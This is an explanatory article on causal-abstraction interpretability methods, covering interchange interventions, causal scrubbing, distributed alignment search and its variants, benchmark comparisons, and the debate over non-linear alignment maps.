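Geiger and colleagues use the framework to compare methods that developed separately, such as causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen part of the network. Changing the input to the network above from (5, 1) to (4, 1) lowers the output by 1, which is the total effect. Keeping the input at (5, 1) but giving y₁ and y₂ their values from (4, 1) lowers the output by 0.5. This is the indirect effect, so the two units carry half of the total. If the indirect effect always equals the total effect, the part is a complete mediator, and the chain from input to mediator to output is an abstraction of the network. But the three hidden units together are a complete mediator whatever they compute, so after mediation analysis has located an effect, the researcher still needs an algorithm to say which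 variable is there.

Ablation, which replaces activations with zeros or averages, corresponds to an even simpler algorithm, whose only intermediate variable records whether the researcher has removed a concept. Because that variable doesn't hold the concept's values, an ablation can show that the network uses the concept but not how.

Sparse autoencoders help with an earlier step, the choice of coordinates. An encoder turns an activation into the strengths of many features, and a decoder turns these back into an activation. If the decoder restored every activation exactly, the pair would serve as an alignment map. In practice some error always remains, so Geiger and colleagues class the result as an approximate transformation. Training doesn't use the algorithm that the network is supposed to implement, so the researcher still has to match features to the algorithm's variables and test the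 match.

Steering adds a vector instead of making a swap, so it fits the framework only if ω translates that addition into an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept such an analysis as a way to learn how to control a network, but argue that it will not show how the network reasons.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing as another test of whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. The researcher again matches variables of the algorithm to parts of the network, but replaces activations only in ways that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a part of the network is thought to hold the carry in 27 + 64, the researcher may replace its activation with the one from 38 + 45, which also carries a one, but not with the one from 18 + 11, which doesn't. Parts that the hypothesis leaves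 out receive activations from random inputs. The hypothesis passes if the network performs about as well as before.

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and draws new inputs at each step. When two later parts of the network use the same activation, scrubbing can give each a value from a different input. Erik calls this treeification, because it unfolds the network into a tree with a separate copy of a part for every path through it. An interchange intervention gives both later parts the same replacement value, so scrubbing can produce mixtures of inputs that an interchange intervention can't.

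In Geiger and colleagues' framework, scrubbing tests a three-variable model much like the one for ablation. The intermediate variable records whether the researcher has scrubbed the network, and under the model, scrubbing should preserve the network's behaviour. The researcher uses the hypothesised algorithm only to select replacement inputs and does not intervene on it.

Erik expects that scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects, though he has not written out a counterexample for every pair of methods he compares. In one example, the network that returns the larger number, the algorithm that computes D passes every swap of y₁ and y₂ when y₃ is still computed from the original input. Scrubbing would replace y₃ with its value on a random input, because the hypothesis doesn't include y₃. If that input is (2, 2), then y₃ is 4, and the output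 for (5, 1) drops from 5 to 4. The hypothesis fails until the researcher adds a variable for the sum and matches it to y₃.

Scrubbing is more lenient in other respects. It compares average performance with and without the replacements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It also never gives a variable a new value, so it can't test what that value would do. For example, an algorithm for a yes-or-no task might follow the right steps but reverse its answer at the end. This algorithm sorts the inputs into the same groups as the correct one, so both get the same score under scrubbing. In an interchange experiment, the reversal would turn every agreement into a disagreement, lowering an IIA of 1 to 0.

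## How does distributed alignment search find a variable?

Finding an alignment in a trained network by testing groups of neurons one by one is rarely practical. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every group of 32 neurons in a layer of 768 would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Even then, the search would miss any variable that lies along directions involving many neurons.

Their 2023 method, distributed alignment search (DAS), treats the directions as unknown numbers and finds them by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. Gradient descent measures an error, changes each number slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The search took about 18 minutes for the same layer.

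### The search step by step

DAS never changes the network. The researcher freezes its weights and keeps the algorithm fixed as well, so only the alignment can improve.

The researcher then generates training examples from the algorithm. Each consists of a base input, a source input and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. For the carrying variable, one example is the base 27 + 64, the source 18 + 11 and the answer 81. Because the algorithm supplies the answers, a program can produce as many examples as the search needs. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 in one experiment.

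The unknown is a matrix R with d rows and k columns, where d is the number of activations in the layer and k is the number of dimensions reserved for the variable. Each column is a direction of length one, perpendicular to the other columns, and all of them start out random. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the swap replaces h_b with

h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

This is the formula for setting a variable along a single direction, extended to k directions, with the new values taken from the source. If the algorithm has two variables, each has its own columns and its own source:

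h′ = h_b + R₁R₁ᵀ(h_s₁ − h_b) + R₂R₂ᵀ(h_s₂ − h_b)

The columns of R₁ are also perpendicular to those of R₂. Together with the directions that belong to no variable, the columns of both matrices form an orthogonal matrix, which rotates activations without stretching them.

The network then finishes its run from h′ and assigns a probability to each possible output. The error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer that the algorithm predicts:

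Loss(R) = −Σ log P( A(b; V ← V(s)) | b, h ← h′ )

The sum runs over all training pairs. A pair contributes 0 if the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 1, and more as that probability falls. The loss can guide the search because it falls with every small improvement, whereas IIA changes only when an answer flips and so couldn't guide it. Once the loss stops falling, the researcher measures IIA, preferably on pairs not used in the search.

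Suppose that in the conjunction network k = 1 and the direction for V₁ lies at some angle from the axis of H₁. At 0 degrees, DAS swaps H₁ itself, and the pair with base [0,1] and source [1,1] gives −0.26 where the algorithm predicts "true". The output rises to −0.06 at 10 degrees and 0.08 at 20 degrees, so the loss on this pair falls as the angle increases. Other pairs limit the angle. For example, base [1,1] with source [1,0] gives the wrong answer from about 24 degrees. Any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gives an IIA of 1, so a perfect score does not identify the 20-degree angle that undoes the network's weights.

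### What the researcher supplies

Gradient descent finds only the directions. The researcher must choose the algorithm, the layer, the token position (the word or piece of a word whose activations the swap changes) and the number of dimensions k. DAS can therefore test only algorithms that someone has thought of. The researcher must also be able to generate inputs on which the variable takes different values.

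To choose the layer and position, researchers usually run a separate search at each candidate location and compare the scores. They also need to try several values of k. If k is too small, the swap may leave part of the variable in the base activation. If k equals d, the swap replaces the whole activation and brings in everything the source run computed there.

Computing power also limits the choice. Geiger and colleagues calculate that a full rotation of all token positions in one layer of BERT would have about 15.4 billion entries, so they searched at a single position. Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution, so they ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result. A low IIA may therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the variable is elsewhere or needs more dimensions, that no rotation can isolate it, or that the search failed.

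### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to the task from the shapes example, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. This time they trained the network instead of setting its weights. It had three hidden layers and reached perfect accuracy on objects it had not seen. They compared three algorithms that solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second computes this only for the left pair, and the third stores the first object and does the rest in the final step.

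They compared DAS with two alignments that use whole neurons. A brute-force search tried groups of neighbouring neurons, and another procedure took the learned rotation and found the closest assignment of single neurons. For the first hidden layer, the best scores were:

| Intermediate variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
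| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance is about 0.5 here. A researcher who tested only whole neurons would have rejected the algorithm that computes both matches, even though it agrees perfectly with the network under a rotation. DAS did not succeed with every algorithm that solves the task, since the score for the first object was low. In the third layer, no learned alignment for any of the three scored above 0.55, presumably because the network has already combined the two comparisons.

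These scores were measured on the same pairs used for the search, so they are somewhat inflated. The perfect alignment also gave each match variable eight dimensions in a layer of 16, so the two variables took up the whole layer. With two dimensions each, the IIA was still 0.97.

### A variable that splits in two

The second experiment used a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", since every taxi is a car. In about half of the examples, a negation reverses the relation. "Not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments", because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies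 the one in the second, and another for whether there is a negation.

DAS found a perfect match in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the subspace for the word relation contained simpler parts. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace to find the identity of a single word in half of the subspace's dimensions. IIA for word identity reached 0.98. They concluded that the subspace held the two words separately and did not encode the relation between them.

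The first test could not have revealed this. If the subspace holds "taxi" and "car", copying it into another sentence still lets later layers work out that the first implies the second. The swap therefore produces the predicted answer whether or not the network has already computed the relation. The algorithm still accurately summarizes how the subspace affects the output, since every pair of words counts as one of two values, but it would be wrong to claim that layer 9 has already computed the relation.

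Geiger and colleagues ran the same test on the network that compares pairs of objects, looking for the first object inside the subspace for the left pair, and got 0.51. That network does seem to keep the result of the comparison without the objects.

The distinction would matter for a model that supposedly checks whether a request comes from someone entitled to correct it. A subspace that held only the requester's name and job title could pass every swap, even though the network would compute entitlement only later. The decomposition test could reveal this, but only if the researcher thought to look for names and job titles.

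### Boundless DAS and a larger model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the need to choose k. In their version, Boundless DAS, the search also learns where each variable's block of rotated coordinates begins and ends. The weight of coordinate i in the block between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ is

M_i = sigmoid((i − b₁) / β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i) / β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so M_i is close to 1 inside the block and close to 0 outside it. During training, the swap uses M_i to mix the base and source values of each coordinate, which lets gradient descent move the boundaries. The researchers gradually reduce β to sharpen the boundaries, and round each M_i to 0 or 1 before measuring IIA.

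They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, each of which would answer every question correctly, and compared the best learned alignment with a random rotation:

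| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Both limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The model's own errors lower IIA, because a swap usually can't correct a wrong answer. Occasionally it does, which is how an IIA of 0.90 can exceed the model's accuracy. The scores favour an account in which Alpaca checks the price against the limits, but they don't completely rule out the other two algorithms, which score above a random rotation.

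The stronger evidence came from applying the alignments to new prompts without further training. An alignment learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on limits of $2.51 and $5.51. For the algorithm with two checks, IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A direction that only pushed the output towards "Yes" should have failed the "True" and "False" test.

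### When the search becomes too powerful

Researchers using Boundless DAS must still choose a token position. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose it. This network selects the positions and the subspace for the swap, using a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the model's activations on both inputs. With the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", a successful swap makes the model continue with "France".

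Sun and colleagues evaluated HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, swapping a city's country should change the answer about its country but not the answer about its language. The score averages the share of swaps that change the intended fact and the share that leave other facts unchanged. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that used a fixed position, but HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

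A search with this much freedom can create the effect it is supposed to discover. Geiger and colleagues had already found above-chance scores on an untrained network with a very large hidden layer. HyperDAS could also score well without locating the fact, because its second network has access to the part of the base prompt that shows which fact is being asked about. It could make an effective swap whenever that fact is the target and do nothing otherwise. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from the second network.

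Sun and colleagues also had to limit how the second network combined positions. During training, it can blend several of them. In some settings, swaps that scored about 94 with blending failed when each base position could receive activations from only one source position. They therefore penalised blending during training and required one-to-one swaps in the evaluation.

HyperDAS's higher score may come partly from finding effective places to intervene, which are not necessarily where the model stores the fact. If a position holds a fact, a swap should read the fact from that position in the source and write it to the same position in the base. For most three-token city names, however, HyperDAS read from the last token and wrote to the one before. A variant that treated both inputs alike scored only 76.9, close to the older method, although most of the drop came from verbs, one of the five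 categories.

### How DAS compares with other methods

In most of these studies, the researchers chose both the task and the competing methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared benchmark with fixed pairs of inputs and a hidden test set. Half of the benchmark tests how well methods locate a given variable. The tasks include addition with carrying and multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered colours as the answer choices.

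For multiple choice, the algorithm first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter printed there. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base, under the letter D, and second in the source, under the letter R. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, the base's second letter. Replacing the base's answer letter with the source's should make it answer R. Because the two swaps should produce different answers, these pairs prevent one variable from being mistaken for the other.

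Mueller and colleagues found that DAS performed best and that the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions, while the other methods use them only to select among existing directions. The result therefore shows that supervision helps to find a variable, but it is weaker evidence about which directions are natural units of the network.

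*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which entries that used nonlinear functions during training improved substantially on the earlier results. Some variables may need nonlinear maps, but a high score is weaker evidence when the map has more freedom.

### Making the search cheaper

Running DAS at every layer of a language model is slow. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first narrows down the candidate locations without gradient descent. It swaps activations at each location across many pairs of inputs and records how the output changes. It does the same for each variable of the algorithm, so that locations and variables have signatures that can be compared. Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, then pairs variables with locations that have similar signatures.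 The researcher can then run DAS at only the selected layers.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on the benchmark's multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They also report results for the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.

| Method | IIA, answer position | IIA, answer letter | Average | Minutes |
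|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 510 |
| DAS at layers chosen by PLOT | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 25 |
| Selected principal components | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 15 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 15 |
| Selected neurons | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 14 |

PLOT made the search about 20 times faster but slightly less accurate. The benchmark's ranking only partly holds in the table. DAS has the best average, but selected principal components locate the answer letter better, and autoencoder features score slightly higher than neurons.

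PLOT can also produce an intervention without DAS. On the task with two pairs of objects, this intervention reached 0.993 using only whole neurons, compared with 0.997 for DAS. The result comes from a newly trained network, so it doesn't contradict the 0.60 that brute-force search reached in the original study. PLOT also multiplies the change in each neuron by an adjustable strength, so it may set neurons to values that the source never produced.

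### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) used DAS as one step in a longer investigation of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model's activations for the months form a circle, so the model might move six steps around it from August to February. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

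The researchers ran DAS separately for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. They searched at the last token, with up to eight dimensions per variable. Just before the second half of layer 18, IIA for the starting month was close to 1. Just after it, that score was about 80 percentage points lower, and IIA for the resulting month reached 1. This shows where the model combines the inputs, but both accounts predict the same pattern.

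To decide between them, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. They took the activation from "6 + 8 =" and copied the part in the relevant subspaces into a question about months. The model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, they copied from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. In over 60% of such swaps, the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (14 or 114 here), and it never answered with a month. Questions with the sums 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both correspond to September.

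The subspace that DAS had found for the resulting month therefore held a sum. As in the BERT experiment, a perfect IIA had confirmed that the subspace affected the output, even though the description of its content was misleading. A swap into a task where "February" and "14" are different answers corrected that description.

Feucht and colleagues also traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that half of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that half to zero reduced it only to 86%. They studied only one model and questions that involve adding, and they did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

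## Can the search succeed on a network that has learned nothing?

DAS fits its directions to the algorithm's predictions, so a high score could reflect the power of the search instead of the workings of the network. Running DAS on an untrained network tests this directly. The network's weights are random, so it has learned no algorithm for the task, and any agreement beyond chance must come from the search.

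Geiger and colleagues ran this check in their 2023 study of DAS, on networks that compare two pairs of objects. IIA stayed at about chance in small untrained networks, but rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

A wider layer gives the search more angles to adjust. A rotation of d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 of them, which is 120 for a layer of 16 units and 499,500 for a layer of 1,000. A wide random layer also computes many different functions of its input, and some weighted sum of them may happen to track whether two objects match.

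Another control keeps the trained network but makes the task arbitrary. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of interpretability methods on linguistic tasks by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, adapts Hewitt and Liang's random-label control from probes to interventions. An ordinary task might test whether swapping the grammatical number of a subject changes the model's next word from "is" to "are". In the control task, the same search has to make the swap produce two unrelated words, such as "dog" and "seven". Nothing in the model's training connects grammatical number with those words, so the control score measures how much the search can achieve without a matching mechanism in the model. Subtracting it from the score on the ordinary task gives the evidence about the model itself.

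### Maps that do more than rotate

Rotations suit variables that lie along directions, but the definition of distributed abstraction allows any invertible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of alignment map to see how this freedom affects the search. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the search can only choose which neurons belong to each variable. The linear map is the rotation used in ordinary DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, a small neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output.

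A layer of a reversible network splits the activation into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G can be any functions with the right input and output sizes, and the search learns them by gradient descent. However complicated they are, the researcher can recover the original activation by subtraction, because b = b′ − G(a′) and a = a′ − F(b). As with a rotation, the researcher runs the map forwards, makes the swap, and then runs the map backwards. Adding layers to the map, or making F and G larger, gives the search more freedom.

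### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a network that meets five conditions implements every algorithm for its task. More exactly, some map exists under which the network and the algorithm agree on every input-restricted intervention, so IIA is 1. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
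- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes the network produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

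None of these conditions requires the network to compute any of the algorithm's intermediate steps. They are also fairly realistic. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Sutter and colleagues prove that random weights satisfy the second condition with probability 1 if the computer doesn't round numbers. The third condition can fail because the final layer of a language model may make a few words impossible to produce, but earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

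The carrying example from earlier shows how the proof works. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the swap sets the carry to zero, so the algorithm predicts 81.

The proof first re-describes the activations so that each coordinate holds a different number for every input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The coordinate reserved for the carry therefore contains a code for the entire problem "27 + 64". A lookup table can translate this code into "carries a one", as the algorithm requires.

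The swap puts the code for 18 + 11 into the carry coordinate and leaves the code for 27 + 64 in the others. No input produces this mixture, so the first step did not assign it an activation, and the proof can assign it any unused one. The two codes together determine the algorithm's answer, 81, so the proof picks an activation from which the network outputs 81. A point very close to the activation for 30 + 51 would work. That activation itself is taken because it already has its own description, but a small enough change to it leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many unused points nearby also give 81.

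The proof repeats this for every mixture and every layer, and uses the leftover neurons to keep information about earlier variables. The network then gives the predicted answer after every swap, but the map, rather than the network, combines the carry with the digits. A different algorithm for addition would change only which activations the proof assigns to the mixtures.

A rotation doesn't have this freedom. Once we know what it does to d linearly independent activations in a d-dimensional layer, we know what it does to every other activation, including the mixtures, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary DAS.

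The proof also doesn't show whether a search could learn such a map. The map in the proof is in effect an infinite lookup table, and a search that uses a limited number of swaps could fill in only part of it. Experiments are needed to determine whether learned maps cause the same problem.

### Small networks

Sutter and colleagues returned to the task with two pairs of objects, in which each object is four numbers. Their trained networks had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of questions correctly. The researchers measured IIA on swaps they had not used in the search.

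Using rotations, they reproduced the 2023 result that the scores for whether each pair matches fall sharply in the third layer. When they used a ten-layer reversible network instead of rotations, these scores were close to perfect in all three layers. The drop therefore shows only where a rotation can no longer separate the two comparisons. Any further conclusion, such as that the network itself stops keeping them apart there, depends on the assumption that the network encodes its variables linearly.

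The researchers then ran the search on an untrained network. With the most complex map and eight coordinates per variable, IIA in the first layer exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. This was the best result of five random starts, so a typical search may score lower. As training progressed, simpler maps also began to score well.

For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed at about 0.5 with every map, even in the trained network. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist if the network meets the conditions. When the researchers trained the reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 0.99 on those same swaps. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 0.55, even on the training swaps. They concluded that the reversible network was too small to learn the complicated map that the full set requires.

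Measurements of the activations fit this explanation. Among 1.28 million inputs, no two had the same activation, so the network had not lost the identity of the first object. But in the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs that did not, compared with only a factor of two in the raw input. Training had pushed together inputs that are equivalent for the task, leaving only tiny differences from which a map could recover the first object.

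### When the right algorithm is known

In these experiments, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained network followed. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to follow a particular one. The new task has three pairs of objects. Let p, q and r record whether the first, second and third pairs match. The correct answer is

(p and q) or (q and r) = q and (p or r)

The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer but suggest different algorithms. The first algorithm stores "p and q" and "q and r", while the second stores q and "p or r". The researchers trained one network so that swaps in its second layer matched the first algorithm, and another so that swaps in the same layer matched the second algorithm. They then froze both networks and searched each for both algorithms.

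| Second layer | Algorithm the network was trained to follow | The other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First network, rotation | perfect | about 0.75 |
| Second network, rotation | perfect | about 0.65 |
| Either network, reversible map | perfect or nearly so | perfect or nearly so |

Searching with rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks, while searching with the reversible map did not distinguish the two. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the result on untrained networks, because researchers usually have a network that solves the task and want the search to help decide between several algorithms that could explain how. The comparison somewhat favours rotations, since training had placed the variables in fixed groups of neurons, which a rotation can easily find.

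### Untrained language models

The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved at many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana".

The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The algorithm answers with the second name if the first person mentioned is also the giver, and with the first if the second person is the giver, as here. Taking the variable's value from a source in which the first person is the giver should therefore change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

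Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task during training. Before training, when none of the models could do the task, the reversible map reached an IIA of 100% in all four. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before. The researchers suggest that late in training, activations in small models point in similar directions, which makes the information in them harder to reach.

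The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they fail its fifth condition. A model that can't do the task can still match an algorithm that can, because IIA counts only the answers after swaps. Without a swap, running the map forwards and then backwards changes nothing, so the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. But when a swap combines coordinates from two inputs, the map can turn the mixture into an activation that happens to produce the right name.

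When IIA is well above the model's ordinary accuracy, the map may therefore be producing the answer. This concern applies to rotations too. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, and infer that these maps may also learn part of the task.

They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A reversible map with eight layers scored close to perfect throughout, even before training began. A map with four layers did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words largely regardless of context. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced. Scores for rotations tracked the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

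The most powerful map's best score hardly changes as the model learns the task, so it doesn't show what the model has learned. The least powerful map that succeeds is more informative, because less and less powerful maps can find the variable as training continues.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. For the untrained model with 31 million parameters, the search made no progress between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then improved suddenly. A researcher who had stopped at 5,000 steps would have concluded that no alignment existed. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more versions of the largest model, trained from different random starting weights, they failed to find an alignment in one of them even though it had learned the task. They attribute this failure to the search settings.

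### Names that the search has not seen

In the main experiment, the training and test sets used the same names but had no sentences in common. The map could therefore have learned facts about individual names, such as which activations make the model output "Kristi". To test this, the researchers repeated the search on the model with 410 million parameters, using one set of names to train the map and another to test it.

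| Model and map | Names shared between sets | New names in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reversible map | perfect | no alignment found |
| Trained, reversible map | perfect | perfect |
| Trained, rotation | close to perfect | reasonably high |

The map works on new names in the trained model but not in the untrained one. In the untrained model, each name has a random vector unrelated to the others, so what the map learns about "Kristi" does not help with a new name. After training, the model treats names in similar ways, so what the map learns from some names can carry over to new ones. The success in the trained model therefore depends on something the model has learned.

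Testing on new items doesn't always expose a map that computes the answer itself instead of finding the computation in the network. In the task with pairs of objects, each object was a set of random numbers, so the test contained objects that the search had not seen. The reversible map still scored over 80% on the untrained network. New objects in that task come from the same small range as the old ones, so a smooth function that fits the old ones will often fit the new ones. A useful test needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in a way that the map can't handle by itself.

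The results with new names are also weak evidence about which algorithm a trained model follows, because the researchers tested only one algorithm for the naming task, and a wrong one might have passed too. When they compared two algorithms for the task with three pairs, the reversible map fitted both on unseen objects.

### The dilemma

These findings create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow any map, they will find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Between these extremes, a more complex map gives a higher score, and no established principle determines how much complexity is acceptable for a given gain in score.

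Researchers who used probes faced the same problem. Besides the random-label control, they tried reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, and measuring how concisely the labels can be described using a probe. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved. Interventions were supposed to settle it by showing what the network uses, but researchers who search for the right intervention must again choose how flexible their method should be.

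They admit that they intuitively favour linear maps for the naming task, because the rotation's score rises with the model's accuracy, but they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case. Even a rotation, which is linear, can find a misleading direction in a trained model.

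### Does every system implement every computation?

Philosophers encountered a similar problem long before anyone searched for algorithms in neural networks. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, say s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we count s₁ and s₃ as A, and s₂ and s₄ as B, the stone goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. If running a program only required a match of this kind, the stone would run the machine's program and every other program of the same length.

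Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used such triviality arguments against simple theories of when a physical system carries out a computation. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that, besides passing through the right sequence of states, the system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way. The stone fails this test because its warming doesn't depend on separate parts the way a program's steps depend on its variables.

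Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, which researchers test with interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents the theorem about alignment maps as an even stronger triviality argument. Unlike the stone, the network in the theorem gives the right answer even when a researcher intervenes on individual variables, and it does so for every algorithm that fits inside it.

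If an inner state gets its meaning from its causal role, a network that implements an algorithm also represents that algorithm's variables. A network that implemented every algorithm would therefore represent the variables of all of them.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements every algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. They understand causal explanation in terms of control and of what would happen if something changed. Even with a very complicated map, a researcher can correctly predict what would happen, find the change to the network that sets a given variable, and set that variable without disturbing the others. Geiger and colleagues see no reason to require more than this for implementation, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains how a system works.

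They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. The circuit computes whether the left pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It never computes whether the right pair matches, but a researcher can work this out, because the right pair matches exactly when the final answer equals the result for the left pair.

Under this new description, the circuit implements the algorithm that first compares each pair and then compares the results. But the interventions are strange. To set "the left pair matches" to false, the researcher has to fix the left comparison at false and replace the rule for the final answer with one that returns the opposite of whether the right pair matches. Many people would deny that this circuit really compares both pairs. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about what makes a good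 explanation, and that good explanations help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances.

Researchers usually want to explain more than the behaviour they have observed. They see only a small sample of what a system does, they may want to know how further training will change it, and most tasks have no complete list of possible inputs. Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, she was not computing sameness in general when she compared the faces.

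To generalise in this way, a network must map new inputs to the right values of the variable by itself. It is more likely to do so if its own computation uses the form in which the variable is encoded than if the variable exists only under an elaborate map. Geiger and colleagues see this as a partial justification for linear maps. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two limits might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

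### Does the reply answer the dilemma?

The experiment with new names supports the reply's central idea. By ordinary IIA, the untrained Pythia model implements the naming algorithm as well as the trained one. But the alignment in the untrained model has no predictive value for new names, so by the standard of Geiger and colleagues it explains nothing about how the model handles names in general.

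They also reply, less convincingly, that the maps in the theorem are too complicated for even reversible networks with many layers to learn. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object. But reversible networks did learn maps for the other two algorithms on that task, both algorithms on the task with three pairs, and the naming task in untrained language models. These maps may differ from the ones in the proof, but they are enough to produce false positives, so a researcher can't rely on the difficulty of the search to prevent them.

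The reply also does not determine which maps to allow. In the trained Pythia model, both the rotation and the reversible map worked with new names, and the reversible map scored higher. If prediction on those names were the only criterion, we would have to prefer the reversible map, which is more powerful but would also find the algorithm in an untrained model when names are shared. Geiger and colleagues explain why the choice of maps matters, but they acknowledge that the right restriction may differ between kinds of systems and tasks, so researchers still have to choose one.

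For language models, the choice may matter less than the theorem suggests. Geiger and colleagues report that they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do encode some variables that way. Rotations are therefore a reasonable starting point. But most searches have looked only for linear encodings, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that there are none.

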